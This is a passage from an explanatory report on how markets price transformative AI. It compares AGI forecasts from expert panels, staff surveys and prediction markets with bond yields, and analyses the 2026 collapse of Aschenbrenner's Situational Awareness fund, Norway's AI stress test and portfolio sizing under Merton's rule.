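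Most of that fall came before OpenAI and Anthropic announced, on the morning of 5 December, that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used online. US security agencies had already urged organisations to upgrade their encryption. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) reported that Bitcoin was down almost 14% at its lowest point on 3 December. With no details available, technology executives and online commentators spread alarming interpretations. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, reported that one executive suggested in a since-deleted post that the findings were worse than breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption.

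Borrowing made the fall worse. On the evening of 4 December, Bitcoin dropped about 10% in half an hour. During the wider collapse, more than 500,000 traders could no longer cover their loans and had to sell. The companies' statement that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public helped the price. Bitcoin recovered from a low of about $41,400 to $44,600, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026).

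The bank Standard Chartered cut its year-end Bitcoin price target from $100,000 to $60,000, although no public evidence shows that AI has broken Bitcoin's own cryptography. Its head of digital-asset research estimated that about two million bitcoins are in wallets whose public keys are visible. Those coins would be at risk if someone learned to work out the matching private keys.

### The three cases compared

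In the table, E marks results supported by a study or at least one dated price movement, and R marks results based on reasoning alone. Most of the evidence is about disappointment, because investors have been through several scares but have never seen AI transform the economy.

| Sector or asset | Early arrival | Late arrival | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | Gain, unless AI soon needs fewer chips (R) | Losses when progress slows (E), then a possible gain (R) | Large loss (E) |
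| Power and data centres | Gain where electricity is available (R) | Power assets hold their value better than servers (R) | Loss for data centres (E); contracts protect some power firms (R) |
| Cloud firms | Gain from computing, but older businesses may suffer (E) | Modest gain (R) | Loss, but smaller than their suppliers' (R) |
| AI labs | Very large gain for the leaders (R) | Loss for labs that run out of funding (R) | Large loss (E) |
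| Software and outsourcing | Loss (E) | Gain at first, then displacement (R) | Fewer AI projects, but safer routine business (R) |
| Labour-heavy services | Gain (E) until rivals catch up (R) | Slower and possibly longer gain (R) | Little change (R) |
| Banks lending to the build-out | AI loans safer, other loans riskier (R) | Loss if debts fall due before revenue arrives (R) | Loss (R) |
| Long government bonds | Unclear, because theory and evidence conflict (E) | Unclear (R) | Gain if weak demand is the cause (E) |
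| Land | Higher rents, but also higher interest rates (R) | Gain in the right places (R) | Little change for most land (R) |
| Commodities | Gain at first, then unclear (R) | Smaller gain (R) | Loss for materials that data centres need (R) |

A gain in the table does not guarantee a good return, because the asset's price may already reflect it. Nvidia's shares rose by nearly 1,415% between the end of 2022 and mid-October 2026. Someone who bought them at the end of that period could lose money even with early arrival if Nvidia's profits grew less than other buyers had expected.

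## Surveys, forecasts and prediction markets compared with asset prices

Researchers can also ask people when they expect AI to transform the economy. The answers are easier to interpret than a bond yield, but they differ by decades, partly because each survey is about a different event.

### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting geopolitical events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

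- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047.

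The 2050 figure is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by their conditional forecasts of when it would arrive gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the late 2050s.

The definition also allows AGI to arrive well before it affects the economy, since a firm has little reason to replace an accountant with a system that does the work slightly better but costs five times as much. However, the question depends on what panelists will later agree on, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2045. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, critics objected to an earlier LEAP question that also asked what panelists would later agree on, and the institute revised its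 report.

Another question in the same round, about how AI's impact by 2040 would rank among past technologies, comes closer to the idea of transformative AI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would rank with agriculture or higher, and superforecasters gave 31.5%. Both groups had raised their expectations since the previous summer. Oddly, experts rated an impact on that scale by 2040 as more likely than AGI by 2039. Averages give more weight than medians to a few very confident people, which may explain part of the gap. Experts may also think that AI could transform the economy without beating top professionals in every office job.

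### Anthropic's staff and the American public

People who build AI expect much faster change. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and US adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, whether or not companies would use it. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

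A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the samples. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults between 11 and 23 August 2026, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll between 9 and 12 August. The adults had volunteered for an online panel, and the analysis left out the 12–21% (depending on the question) who answered "don't know". When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the 39% rose to 44%.

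Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into the economic model behind *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The median adult's answers implied US growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%, which is above the 15% in the most extreme of the model's published scenarios. The largest source of the gap was the difference in how much time people thought AI would save them on a task. Neither group is neutral, since the employees see the newest models before the public does but work for a company whose value depends on those models.

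The boldest forecasts often concern something easier to achieve, or leave the event undefined. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares LEAP with two other sources. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published on 8 October 2026, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI that can take over the coding at an AI lab (an "automated coder") in 2028.

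| Who | When | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees AI beats top professionals in office work | 2050 if it happens this century; 80% chance that it does |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 if it happens this century; 80% chance that it does |
| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% say yes |
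| US adults | August 2026 | The same | 39% say yes |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | AI can replace an AI lab's coders | 2028 |
| Benaich | October 2026 | "AGI" | 2027 |

### Which forecasters have done well

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, experts somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI released an AI solution to one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

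Forecasters have been too cautious about what AI can do, which is a reason to move LEAP's dates earlier, though it is hard to know by how much. But Todd also points out that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Their record on economic effects matters more for pricing a thirty-year bond, but those forecasts have barely begun to be tested.

A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. Five had reached their deadlines by 4 September 2026, and only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would make radiologists obsolete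 by 2021. A prediction may become famous because it is extreme, so these five are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

Changes in forecasters' AGI timelines have had no obvious connection with bond yields. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*, well-known forecasters mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again between January and April 2026. The thirty-year real yield rose in all three periods.

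### Prediction markets

Metaculus lets people forecast without staking money. In the data that Andrews and Farboodi used, its users had put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95% since autumn 2023, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about 20% for AGI by 2039. Differences in who answers probably explain some of the gap, but the two groups very likely also meant different things by "human-level AI" and "AGI". Chow and colleagues think the argument for trusting market prices does not apply to Metaculus, because nobody there can make money by correcting a mistake.

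Traders in prediction markets buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 44 cents suggests a probability of roughly 44%. In April 2026, prices on the exchange Kalshi implied a 15% chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030, as shown on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. The contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, which it could do for commercial reasons or avoid doing for legal ones. A rival's success would not count.

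The 44% is only a rough estimate of the probability. Suppose the exchange pays no interest on stakes, and a trader could earn 4% a year on Treasuries until the end of 2029. At that rate, a dollar paid at the end of 2029 was worth about 86.5 cents in April 2026. Buying "yes" at 44 cents has a higher expected return than Treasuries only if the trader thinks the chance is above 51%, and buying "no" at 56 cents does only if the trader thinks it is below 35%. For anyone with an estimate in between, Treasuries offer the better expected return. A fee of one cent a contract would widen that range to 34–52%, while interest on stakes would narrow it.

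Time and fees matter less for short contracts. A trader who was sure that OpenAI would not announce AGI in 2026 could have bought "no" at 85 cents and made almost 18% in under nine months. Either traders thought an announcement was a real possibility, or too few sceptics had enough money on the exchange to move the price.

Thin trading is a plausible explanation, judging by an earlier contract. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* shows that a Polymarket contract on that event attracted $358,000 in trades from 1,000 traders. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that bets on a single OpenAI model release reached nearly $10 million in a week. People seem to prefer bets that pay off soon, and a professional could not earn much by correcting the price of the smaller contract. Drew also reported that companies were trying to stop employees from betting with confidential information.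 Such bets might make prices more accurate, but they would discourage outsiders from trading.

Chow and colleagues want markets in long-run GDP growth, which would avoid the problem of defining AGI. Prices in those markets would still understate the chance of a boom. In the earlier ten-year bond example, where everyone believes a boom has a 20% chance, investors would pay less than 4 cents for a contract that paid $1 only in the boom, because they would have little use for the money by then. A safe bond would cost 66 cents. A trader who divided the first price by the second, without adjusting for how little investors would value money in a boom, would infer a probability of about 6%.

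### How far the forecasts conflict with bonds and shares

The LEAP forecast can't be said to conflict with bond yields, because nobody knows precisely enough what yields would be without AI. The experts' answers imply roughly a 48% chance of AGI by the end of 2056. If a dollar became worthless when AGI arrived, that chance would add about 2.2 percentage points to a thirty-year real yield. Added to the 2.5% yield in the example without AI, this gives 4.7%, well above the 3.28% recorded on 2 December 2026. The total would match the recorded yield if only 44% of those arrivals made money worthless and the rest left its value unchanged. If the yield without AI were 1.5% instead, the share needed would be 86%.

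The Anthropic survey is harder to reconcile with the actual ten-year real yield, which was 2.91% on 2 December. If growth were certain to reach the implied rate in 2030 and stay there through 2036, the same assumptions (γ of 1, impatience of 1%, ordinary growth of 1.5%) would give a yield of about 5.2% using the median adult's answer and 13.4% using the median employee's. If growth were that high only in 2030, the yields would be 2.9% and 4.1%.

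So even the public's answers, taken literally, imply faster growth than bond prices seem to reflect, unless the boom is brief or something else is holding yields down. More likely, the respondents do not think about bonds this way. The 5.4% comes from a model of their answers about tasks, and many might reject it as a GDP forecast. They also have little influence on bond prices. A survey counts a person with no savings and a pension fund manager equally, but the manager's trades affect prices far more.

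Share prices are little help in judging whether staff or the public have the more accurate forecasts. Anthropic's listing price is compatible with ordinary growth, and an employee who expects 17% growth could still doubt that shareholders would keep the profits.

### The dilemma of 2023

Real rates were low in January 2023, and Chow and colleagues thought it more likely that transformative AI was far off than that markets were badly mistaken, because traders who spot a mispricing have a strong incentive to correct it. They calculated that if real rates should have been three percentage points higher, privately held Treasuries were overpriced by about $2 trillion, or $1 trillion counting only bonds with more than ten years to maturity.

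Bondholders would lose that much if everyone changed their minds at once. An investor who changes their mind first can make much less, because they must wait for others to follow.

Their examples of prescient markets involved shorter waits for confirmation. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, stock traders seem to have identified the responsible firm before investigators did. In 1954, the economist Armen Alchian saw that lithium producers' share prices had soared and correctly guessed that the new hydrogen bomb used lithium. In both cases, a few knowledgeable people could move the price of one small asset and expect confirmation within months. A thirty-year bond is part of an enormous market, and confirmation might take decades.

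Commenters on the post by Chow and colleagues disagreed about whether traders had considered the question. One argued that prices combine only the thinking traders actually do, and that traders had not assigned any probability to transformative AI. Another replied that this would be surprising, since traders who ignore an important probability miss a chance to profit. A third said that the trading firm Jane Street, where many employees follow debates about AI, does not make multi-year bets on interest rates, so an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars.

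The first commenter's objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. PIMCO and several Federal Reserve officials have since published views on how AI affects interest rates, so investor ignorance is a poor explanation for current long-term yields. Investors may still know the arguments but give them little weight because they face quarterly performance reviews.

The commenters also argued about the early weeks of Covid-19. Forum members were warning about the virus by 26 January 2020, and some were stocking up on supplies in early February, but US shares did not start to fall sharply until 20 February. Some commenters thought this showed that markets could miss an obvious danger. Another pointed out that 21 February was the first day on which several countries besides China each reported at least ten new cases, so investors may have been waiting for evidence of wider spread. Even if the market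 was late, people who bet against it in January waited less than a month, while an investor with the same advantage in AI might wait fifteen years.

Selling bonds because one expects extinction pays only if other investors come to fear it before it happens. Chow and colleagues accept this, but think that ignoring the trade for this reason requires believing both that AI will take over almost overnight and that market prices will not react beforehand. They also suggest borrowing at today's rates to fund charitable work now, which is worthwhile whether or not investors ever change their minds. That advice works best for a foundation that can borrow cheaply, since someone who pays 9% on a personal loan cannot take advantage of a Treasury yield that is one percentage point too low.

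The dilemma also leaves out a third possibility, that investors expect transformative AI but real rates stay low because of Maresca's excluded workers, Caballero's rich savers or ordinary precautionary saving. Anyone who accepts one of these explanations can believe in both short timelines and efficient markets.

### Scoring the bond trade

Chow and colleagues proposed betting that real rates would rise. One way was to sell short LTPZ, a fund that holds long-term TIPS. A short seller borrows shares in the fund, sells them, and hopes to buy them back later at a lower price. The fund had a duration of 20 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in yields would lower its price by about 20%.

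The thirty-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 3.28% on 2 December 2026. That rise of 1.68 points implies a fall of about 29% in the bond's price. Multiplying 1.68 by 20 gives 34%, which overstates the fall because each further rise in yield takes its percentage from a price that has already fallen.

The short seller did not keep all of that, because short sellers owe the fund's income to the lender of the shares. If the fund's real yield averaged 2.3% and inflation averaged 3%, its income over 3.9 years came to about 23%. Including that income, an investor in the fund would have lost roughly 12%, so a person who sold $100 of it short would have gained $12. Interest on the $100 from the sale, at 4.5% a year, could have added $19, for a total gain of about $31 before fees. Small investors often receive little or none of this interest, so many would have gained closer to $12.

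The trade therefore made money, but much of the profit came in the first ten months. Between October 2023 and December 2025, the yield rose by about 0.1 percentage points, and the cost of holding the position used up nearly all the gain. A seller who received no interest would have lost around 10% over that period.

Chow and colleagues also mentioned a fund that bets against ordinary long Treasuries with threefold leverage. It would lose about 27% if yields fell by half a percentage point, so an investor who used it could have been right about 2026 but sold after losses in 2024. In hindsight, buying Nvidia at the end of 2022 was a far more profitable way to bet on AI, although Nvidia has since outperformed almost every other investment.

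The profit is weak evidence for the reasoning behind the trade. Tighter monetary policy and heavy borrowing can explain much of the rise in yields, and someone who sold the same bonds out of worry about government deficits would have made the same profit. Suppose an observer initially saw a 20% chance that investors would come to expect transformative AI by late 2026, and thought a rise in yields this large was 60% likely if they did and 30% likely if they did not. The rise should increase the observer's estimate from 20% to only 33%.

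The timing of the gains is another reason for doubt. Real yields fell during Christensen and Rudebusch's three-day windows around AI releases, so a short seller would have lost money when the news was most clearly about AI and made it back on other days.

The profit also does not show that the market was inefficient in 2023. Chow and colleagues explain that an efficient price is only the best guess from public information and will almost certainly turn out to be wrong. Investors in January 2023 could have weighed everything they knew correctly and then learned about stubborn inflation, trillion-dollar data-centre budgets and AI that solved famous mathematics problems. Showing that they were making a mistake would require a method that repeatedly beat the market, and a single bet on interest rates over four years is not enough to establish that.

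## How funds that bet on AI have fared

Selling long-term bonds is an indirect way to bet on transformative AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started a hedge fund to bet on it more directly. The fund is named after *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 series of essays, which argued that artificial general intelligence was plausible by 2027. Money that was in the fund at the start of 2026 had grown more than fivefold by the end of June, but the fund lost two-thirds of its value in July.

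### A bet on early arrival

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund bet that increasingly powerful AI would require an enormous build-out of chips, memory, data centres and power, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) describes its investments in electricity suppliers and Bitcoin miners, which already have the large grid connections that data centres need. The fund also bought a stake in Anthropic while it was private, and bet against software companies such as Adobe, whose products AI might replace.

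The fund started with a few hundred million dollars. Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that it managed $1.5 billion by October 2025, and Barchart reported that it managed more than $20 billion by June 2026. It returned roughly 200% in 2025, about 270% in the first five months of 2026 and 439% in the first six. The last two figures imply a gain of about 46% in June alone.

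Gains that fast required borrowed money and a few very large positions. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Aschenbrenner borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet That Unraveled* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the fund had more than $11 billion in two memory-chip makers, Micron and SanDisk, at the end of June. The fund had eight employees, four of whom worked on investments.

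### The margin calls of July 2026

In July, investors began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would earn enough. Between 30 June and 29 July, Micron's shares fell 36%, SanDisk's 55% and those of the power supplier Bloom Energy 46%, while the S&P 500 fell only 2%. The fund's bets against software companies also lost money, because investors who became less confident in AI infrastructure were buying software shares again. Such bets usually protect a fund when the market falls, but these also depended on rapid AI progress, so both sides of the portfolio lost money at the same time.

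Banks that had lent to the fund made margin calls, which are demands for more collateral when a borrower's assets lose value. Aschenbrenner sold shares to meet them, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and were betting against those shares, expecting it to be forced to sell. In a letter to investors, Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run. The run came from lenders, since many of the fund's investors had agreed to lock up their money for years, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*.

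Aschenbrenner also tried to sell private holdings, including $3.5 billion of the Anthropic stake, but the deal failed. Before the market opened on 30 July, Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel bought most of the listed shares at more than 10% below their market value. Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen of Reuters put the fund's public share portfolio at $16 billion and reported that many of the shares had risen since the sale. The fund repaid its lenders, kept its Anthropic stake and had about $10 billion left.

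Semafor compared the episode to the 2021 collapse of Archegos, an investment firm that had also borrowed heavily to buy shares in a few companies. *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reported that the SEC sent subpoenas to major banks in August for information about the fund's trading. Such an inquiry does not imply wrongdoing, and the fund said it would cooperate.

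### What the returns add up to

In a later letter, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. These figures are consistent with the first-half gain of 439% that he reported a few days before the sale to Citadel. A gain of 439% turns $100 into $539, and a 65% loss then leaves about $189.

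| Period in 2026 | Return | Value of $100 invested on 1 January |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | +439% | $539 |
| July | −67% | $178 |
| August and September | About +6% | $188.50 |

To get back to $539, the fund would have to gain 186%.

People who invested later did much worse. Someone who put in $100 at the end of May, when the fund was up about 270% for the year, had about $51 at the end of September. The trading firm Jane Street, an investor in the fund, said that after July its stake was flat for the year, although the fund was still up about 80%, possibly because Jane Street had added money during the year. The firm lost roughly $15 billion in July, partly on this stake and partly on Asian shares, according to Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*.

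The fund's reported peak of $45 billion is harder to reconcile with these returns. A fund with $10 billion left after losing 67% would have started July with about $30 billion. The $45 billion may include borrowed money or money that investors added in July.

### What a 13F leaves out

Outsiders learn about a hedge fund's holdings mainly from Form 13F, a quarterly filing. Managers must file it if they control at least $100 million of certain securities, mostly shares and funds traded on US exchanges, according to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026). They have 45 days after the quarter ends to file, so a new filing may list positions the manager sold weeks ago.

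The form leaves out bets against shares, shares that trade only abroad, stakes in private companies, cash and debt. Hedgeweek pointed out that it therefore did not show two of Situational Awareness's most successful investments, Anthropic and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix.

These omissions were large in July. The June filing listed $20.24 billion of holdings. A 67% loss on a $30 billion fund is about $20 billion, nearly the filing's whole total. The listed shares did not fall to zero, so much of the loss must have come from positions the form did not cover. These probably included SK Hynix and the bets against software companies, and may also have included contracts with banks that pay out as if the fund owned the shares.

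Options can instead inflate the total. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price, and the fund reports it on the form as if it owned the share. The right to buy $100 of shares might cost $10, but the filing would show $100.

The September filing listed $1.58 billion, 92% less than in June. *13F-Filing* (Klotter, 2026), an article for the German site Börse Online, treated this as a 92% fall in the fund's value, but the fund actually lost 65% that quarter, according to the investor letter.

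The two figures can differ. Suppose a fund owns $20 billion of listed shares and $10 billion of private stakes, and owes banks $10 billion, so its investors' money is worth $20 billion. If the shares fall 40% and the fund sells them all, it receives $12 billion, repays the banks and has $2 billion in cash as well as its private stakes. Its investors have lost 40%, but its disclosed holdings have fallen by 100%.

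By the end of September, Situational Awareness was probably worth a little over $10 billion, so the $1.58 billion of holdings in its filing covered at most about 15% of the fund. Roughly $1 billion of those holdings were call options. The filing omits the options' prices and expiry dates, so nobody can work out the fund's real exposure from it (Beren, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*).

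### October and the Anthropic stake

The fund resumed trading listed shares in September, shortly before AI shares fell sharply in October. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, the fund's largest disclosed position at the end of September was about $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian firm that rents out AI computing power. It also held call options on SanDisk, Bloom Energy, the cloud provider Nebius and a fund of memory-chip makers.

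SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October and Nebius's fell 35%. If the fund kept its whole SharonAI position, it lost about $255 million on it, or roughly 2.5% of the fund's value. Its loss on the call options could not have exceeded their value at the start of the month. These positions alone could not have caused a loss as large as July's, but the filing does not show whether the fund kept them or what else it owned.

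The Anthropic stake matters more. It made up about 20% of the fund's assets in June, and its share must have grown when the rest of the portfolio collapsed. The $3.5 billion that Aschenbrenner tried to sell in July would alone have been about a third of the fund's remaining assets. The fund first invested in February 2025, when Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion. The company was worth about 24 times as much when it listed in November 2026, but the fund's shares gained less because Anthropic had issued new ones in the meantime.

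After the listing, about 70% of the portfolio was in public companies and 30% in private ones, roughly the reverse of the split in August. Part of that change may be Anthropic moving from the private category to the public one. The shares sold at $83 in the offering and closed at $97.17 on their first day, but traded as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026).

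Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had become more careful, and summed up its new approach as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." The fund's thesis has hardly changed. He expects the leading AI labs to have annualised revenue above $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $131 billion in the autumn of 2026, so if he means only those two, their revenue would have to grow more than sevenfold in little over a year to meet his forecast.

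### Other funds with AI exposure

Funds with the same thesis often own the same shares. TBPN Digest (2025) reported that the power company Vistra was among the three largest holdings of both Situational Awareness and Value Aligned Research, another AI-focused hedge fund, which managed over $3 billion. An investor who splits money between two such funds may get little diversification, and if one fund has to sell quickly, the other's holdings lose value too.

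Exchange-traded AI funds are also concentrated, but many do not borrow. A fund with no debt, split equally between Micron and SanDisk on 30 June, would have lost about 46% by 29 July, but no bank could have forced it to sell.

Broad index funds are exposed to AI even if nobody running them decided to bet on it. Most hold companies in proportion to their market value, so a company's weight rises with its share price. If AI companies make up a third of an index and double in value while everything else stays flat, they become half of it. A 50% fall in AI shares would then lower the index by 25%, compared with about 17% before they doubled.

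In July, the S&P 500 barely moved while memory-chip shares collapsed, because most of its other companies had little to do with memory chips and some, such as the software firms, gained. A wider loss of confidence that hit the largest technology companies would be much harder for the index to absorb.

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, is a good example of this exposure. It owns parts of about 7,200 companies and roughly 1.5% of the world's listed shares, according to RTÉ's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks*. Yet technology makes up about a third of its share portfolio, according to DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026). The government requires the fund to stay close to a global index, so its managers have almost no room to sell AI shares or hold much cash, even if they think prices are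 too high. Pension funds that track similar indices have much the same exposure.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has so far gained from its exposure to AI. It lost 636 billion kroner in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because of large US technology companies, according to The Next Web's *Norway's $2.2 trillion sovereign wealth fund posts a 1.9% loss* (2026). But it made a record 1,753 billion kroner over the first half of the year, so it earned about 2,400 billion in the second quarter. In August, its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, warned that a sharp correction could wipe out much of the wealth the fund had built up over 30 years.

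### Norway's stress test

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* estimates how much the fund could lose in several hypothetical crises, based on its portfolio at the end of 2025, when it was worth 21,286 billion kroner. In the "AI correction" scenario, AI spending fails to raise productivity. Investors expect lower profits and demand a higher equity premium, and the damage spreads as people feel poorer and borrowing becomes harder. Central banks cut interest rates, so bonds gain value.

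| Scenario | Shares | Bonds | Whole fund | Loss in kroner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI correction | −53% | +10% | −35% | 7,439 billion |
| Fragmented world (trade blocs and tariffs) | −49% | −5% | −37% | 7,799 billion |
| Regional debt crisis | −39% | −15% | −32% | 6,885 billion |
| Extreme weather | −24% | −10% | −20% | 4,272 billion |

To get these numbers, the managers estimate how each crisis would change dividend growth, the equity premium, expected inflation, real interest rates and the term premium, then recalculate the value of the fund's assets. The crises are severe but unlikely, and the managers assign no probabilities to them.

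The AI scenario is worse than any past crisis the fund has simulated. The present portfolio would lose 29.8% if markets repeated their moves of May 2008 to February 2009. The AI scenario is also much harsher than the one from a year earlier, in which shares fell by 29%, according to AsianInvestor's *World's largest SWF maintains tech stance despite DeepSeek AI shock*. Norges Bank Investment Management made the scenario more severe because AI spending had grown and the market had become more concentrated. An expert quoted by DW in August 2026 put the fund's total loss in an AI correction at about 18%, which seems to come from the older test.

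The 10% gain on bonds, worth 582 billion kroner, offsets only about 7% of the fund's loss on shares. The gain also depends on central banks being able to cut rates. If bonds instead lost 14.4%, as they do in the fund's simulation of the 2022 rate increases, the total loss would be about 42%. The managers warn that several crises could happen at once and cause larger losses than any one of them.

The test also covers only one way AI could hurt the fund. It omits a scenario in which transformative AI arrives early, real interest rates jump and some of today's largest companies lose their business.

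### A correct thesis and a sound position

Situational Awareness was right about the building boom. Demand for AI computing power was still growing when the fund nearly failed, and Micron's latest quarterly revenue was up 379% from a year earlier. The fund's forced sale to Citadel on 30 July was costly because SanDisk's shares then recovered. The fund's September filing values options on 105,000 SanDisk shares at $182.7 million, which implies a share price of about $1,740, 71% higher than on 29 July. An investor who had held SanDisk since the end of June without borrowing was down 55% at the end of July, but 23% by the end of September.

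The July losses are therefore weak evidence against the thesis. The earlier gains also do little to support its boldest part, since a fund that expected rapid but ordinary growth in AI could have bought the same shares and earned the same returns.

Survivorship bias makes the record harder to interpret. Journalists wrote about Situational Awareness because it had grown so quickly, while funds that made similar bets and closed got much less attention. If 1,000 managers each make a bet with a 1% chance of paying off fivefold, about ten will succeed by luck alone. Situational Awareness nearly failed, and might have lost everything with the same thesis and portfolio if nobody had agreed to buy its shares that night.

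The fund has also existed for only about two years, all during one building boom. Most of its positions depended on that boom continuing, so its monthly returns are closer to a single observation than to two dozen independent ones. Separating skill from luck would require the results of every fund that made such bets, including those that closed, over more than one boom.

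## Concentrated and diversified positions compared

An investor who is right about AI can still bet the wrong amount on it. The position with the highest expected return can be a poor choice if most of that return comes from one unlikely outcome.

Suppose an investor has $1 to put in a basket of AI shares or in a diversified fund, and must leave it there until one of three things has happened:

| | Early arrival | Slow progress | Bust | Average |
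|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | 50% | 30% | |
| AI basket | $4.00 | $1.30 | $0.30 | $1.54 |
| Diversified fund | $1.60 | $1.35 | $0.75 | $1.22 |

The AI basket has a much higher average return, but it beats the fund only if transformative AI arrives early, which has a one-in-five chance. In a bust, it loses 70% of the money invested.

How much that loss matters depends on γ, the investor's risk aversion. An investor with a γ of 1 has what economists call logarithmic utility: doubling their money always adds the same amount of satisfaction, and halving it always takes that amount away. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed sum that such an investor would find equally attractive. To calculate it, one raises each outcome to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

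AI basket: 4^0.2 × 1.3^0.5 × 0.3^0.3 = 1.05

Diversified fund: 1.6^0.2 × 1.35^0.5 × 0.75^0.3 = 1.17

This investor should therefore prefer the fund, despite its lower average. The best mix has about 22% in the AI basket, on top of any AI shares the fund already owns. Its certainty equivalent is $1.18, barely more than that of the fund alone. For an investor with a γ of 2, the best allocation to the basket is zero.

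### Merton's rule and long-run growth

In 1969, Merton, in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection Under Uncertainty*, solved a simpler version of this problem, in which the investor divides money between a safe asset and a risky one:

share in the risky asset = expected excess return ÷ (γ × variance)

The excess return is what the risky asset earns above the safe one. Variance is the square of volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. Elm Wealth's *Merton Share Derivations* (2024) notes that Paul Samuelson published a companion paper in which the investor could trade only at set intervals, while Merton's investor could trade continuously.

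Because the rule divides by the square of volatility, it gives much smaller allocations to concentrated positions. Suppose γ is 2 and investors expect shares to earn five percentage points a year more than safe bonds. If the whole market has a volatility of 16%, the rule gives an allocation of 98% of the portfolio. For a single company with the same expected return and a volatility of 40%, the allocation is 16%. To put everything in that company, the investor would have to expect an excess return of 32% a year.

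Merton's rule is less reliable for a bet on transformative AI because it assumes that prices move in many small steps and never jump. If cash were the only alternative to the AI basket in the example, the rule with a γ of 1 would put 32% in the basket, while the exact calculation gives 57%. The rule is too cautious here because most of the basket's variance comes from the chance of a fourfold gain, and the formula counts large gains as risk just as it does large losses.

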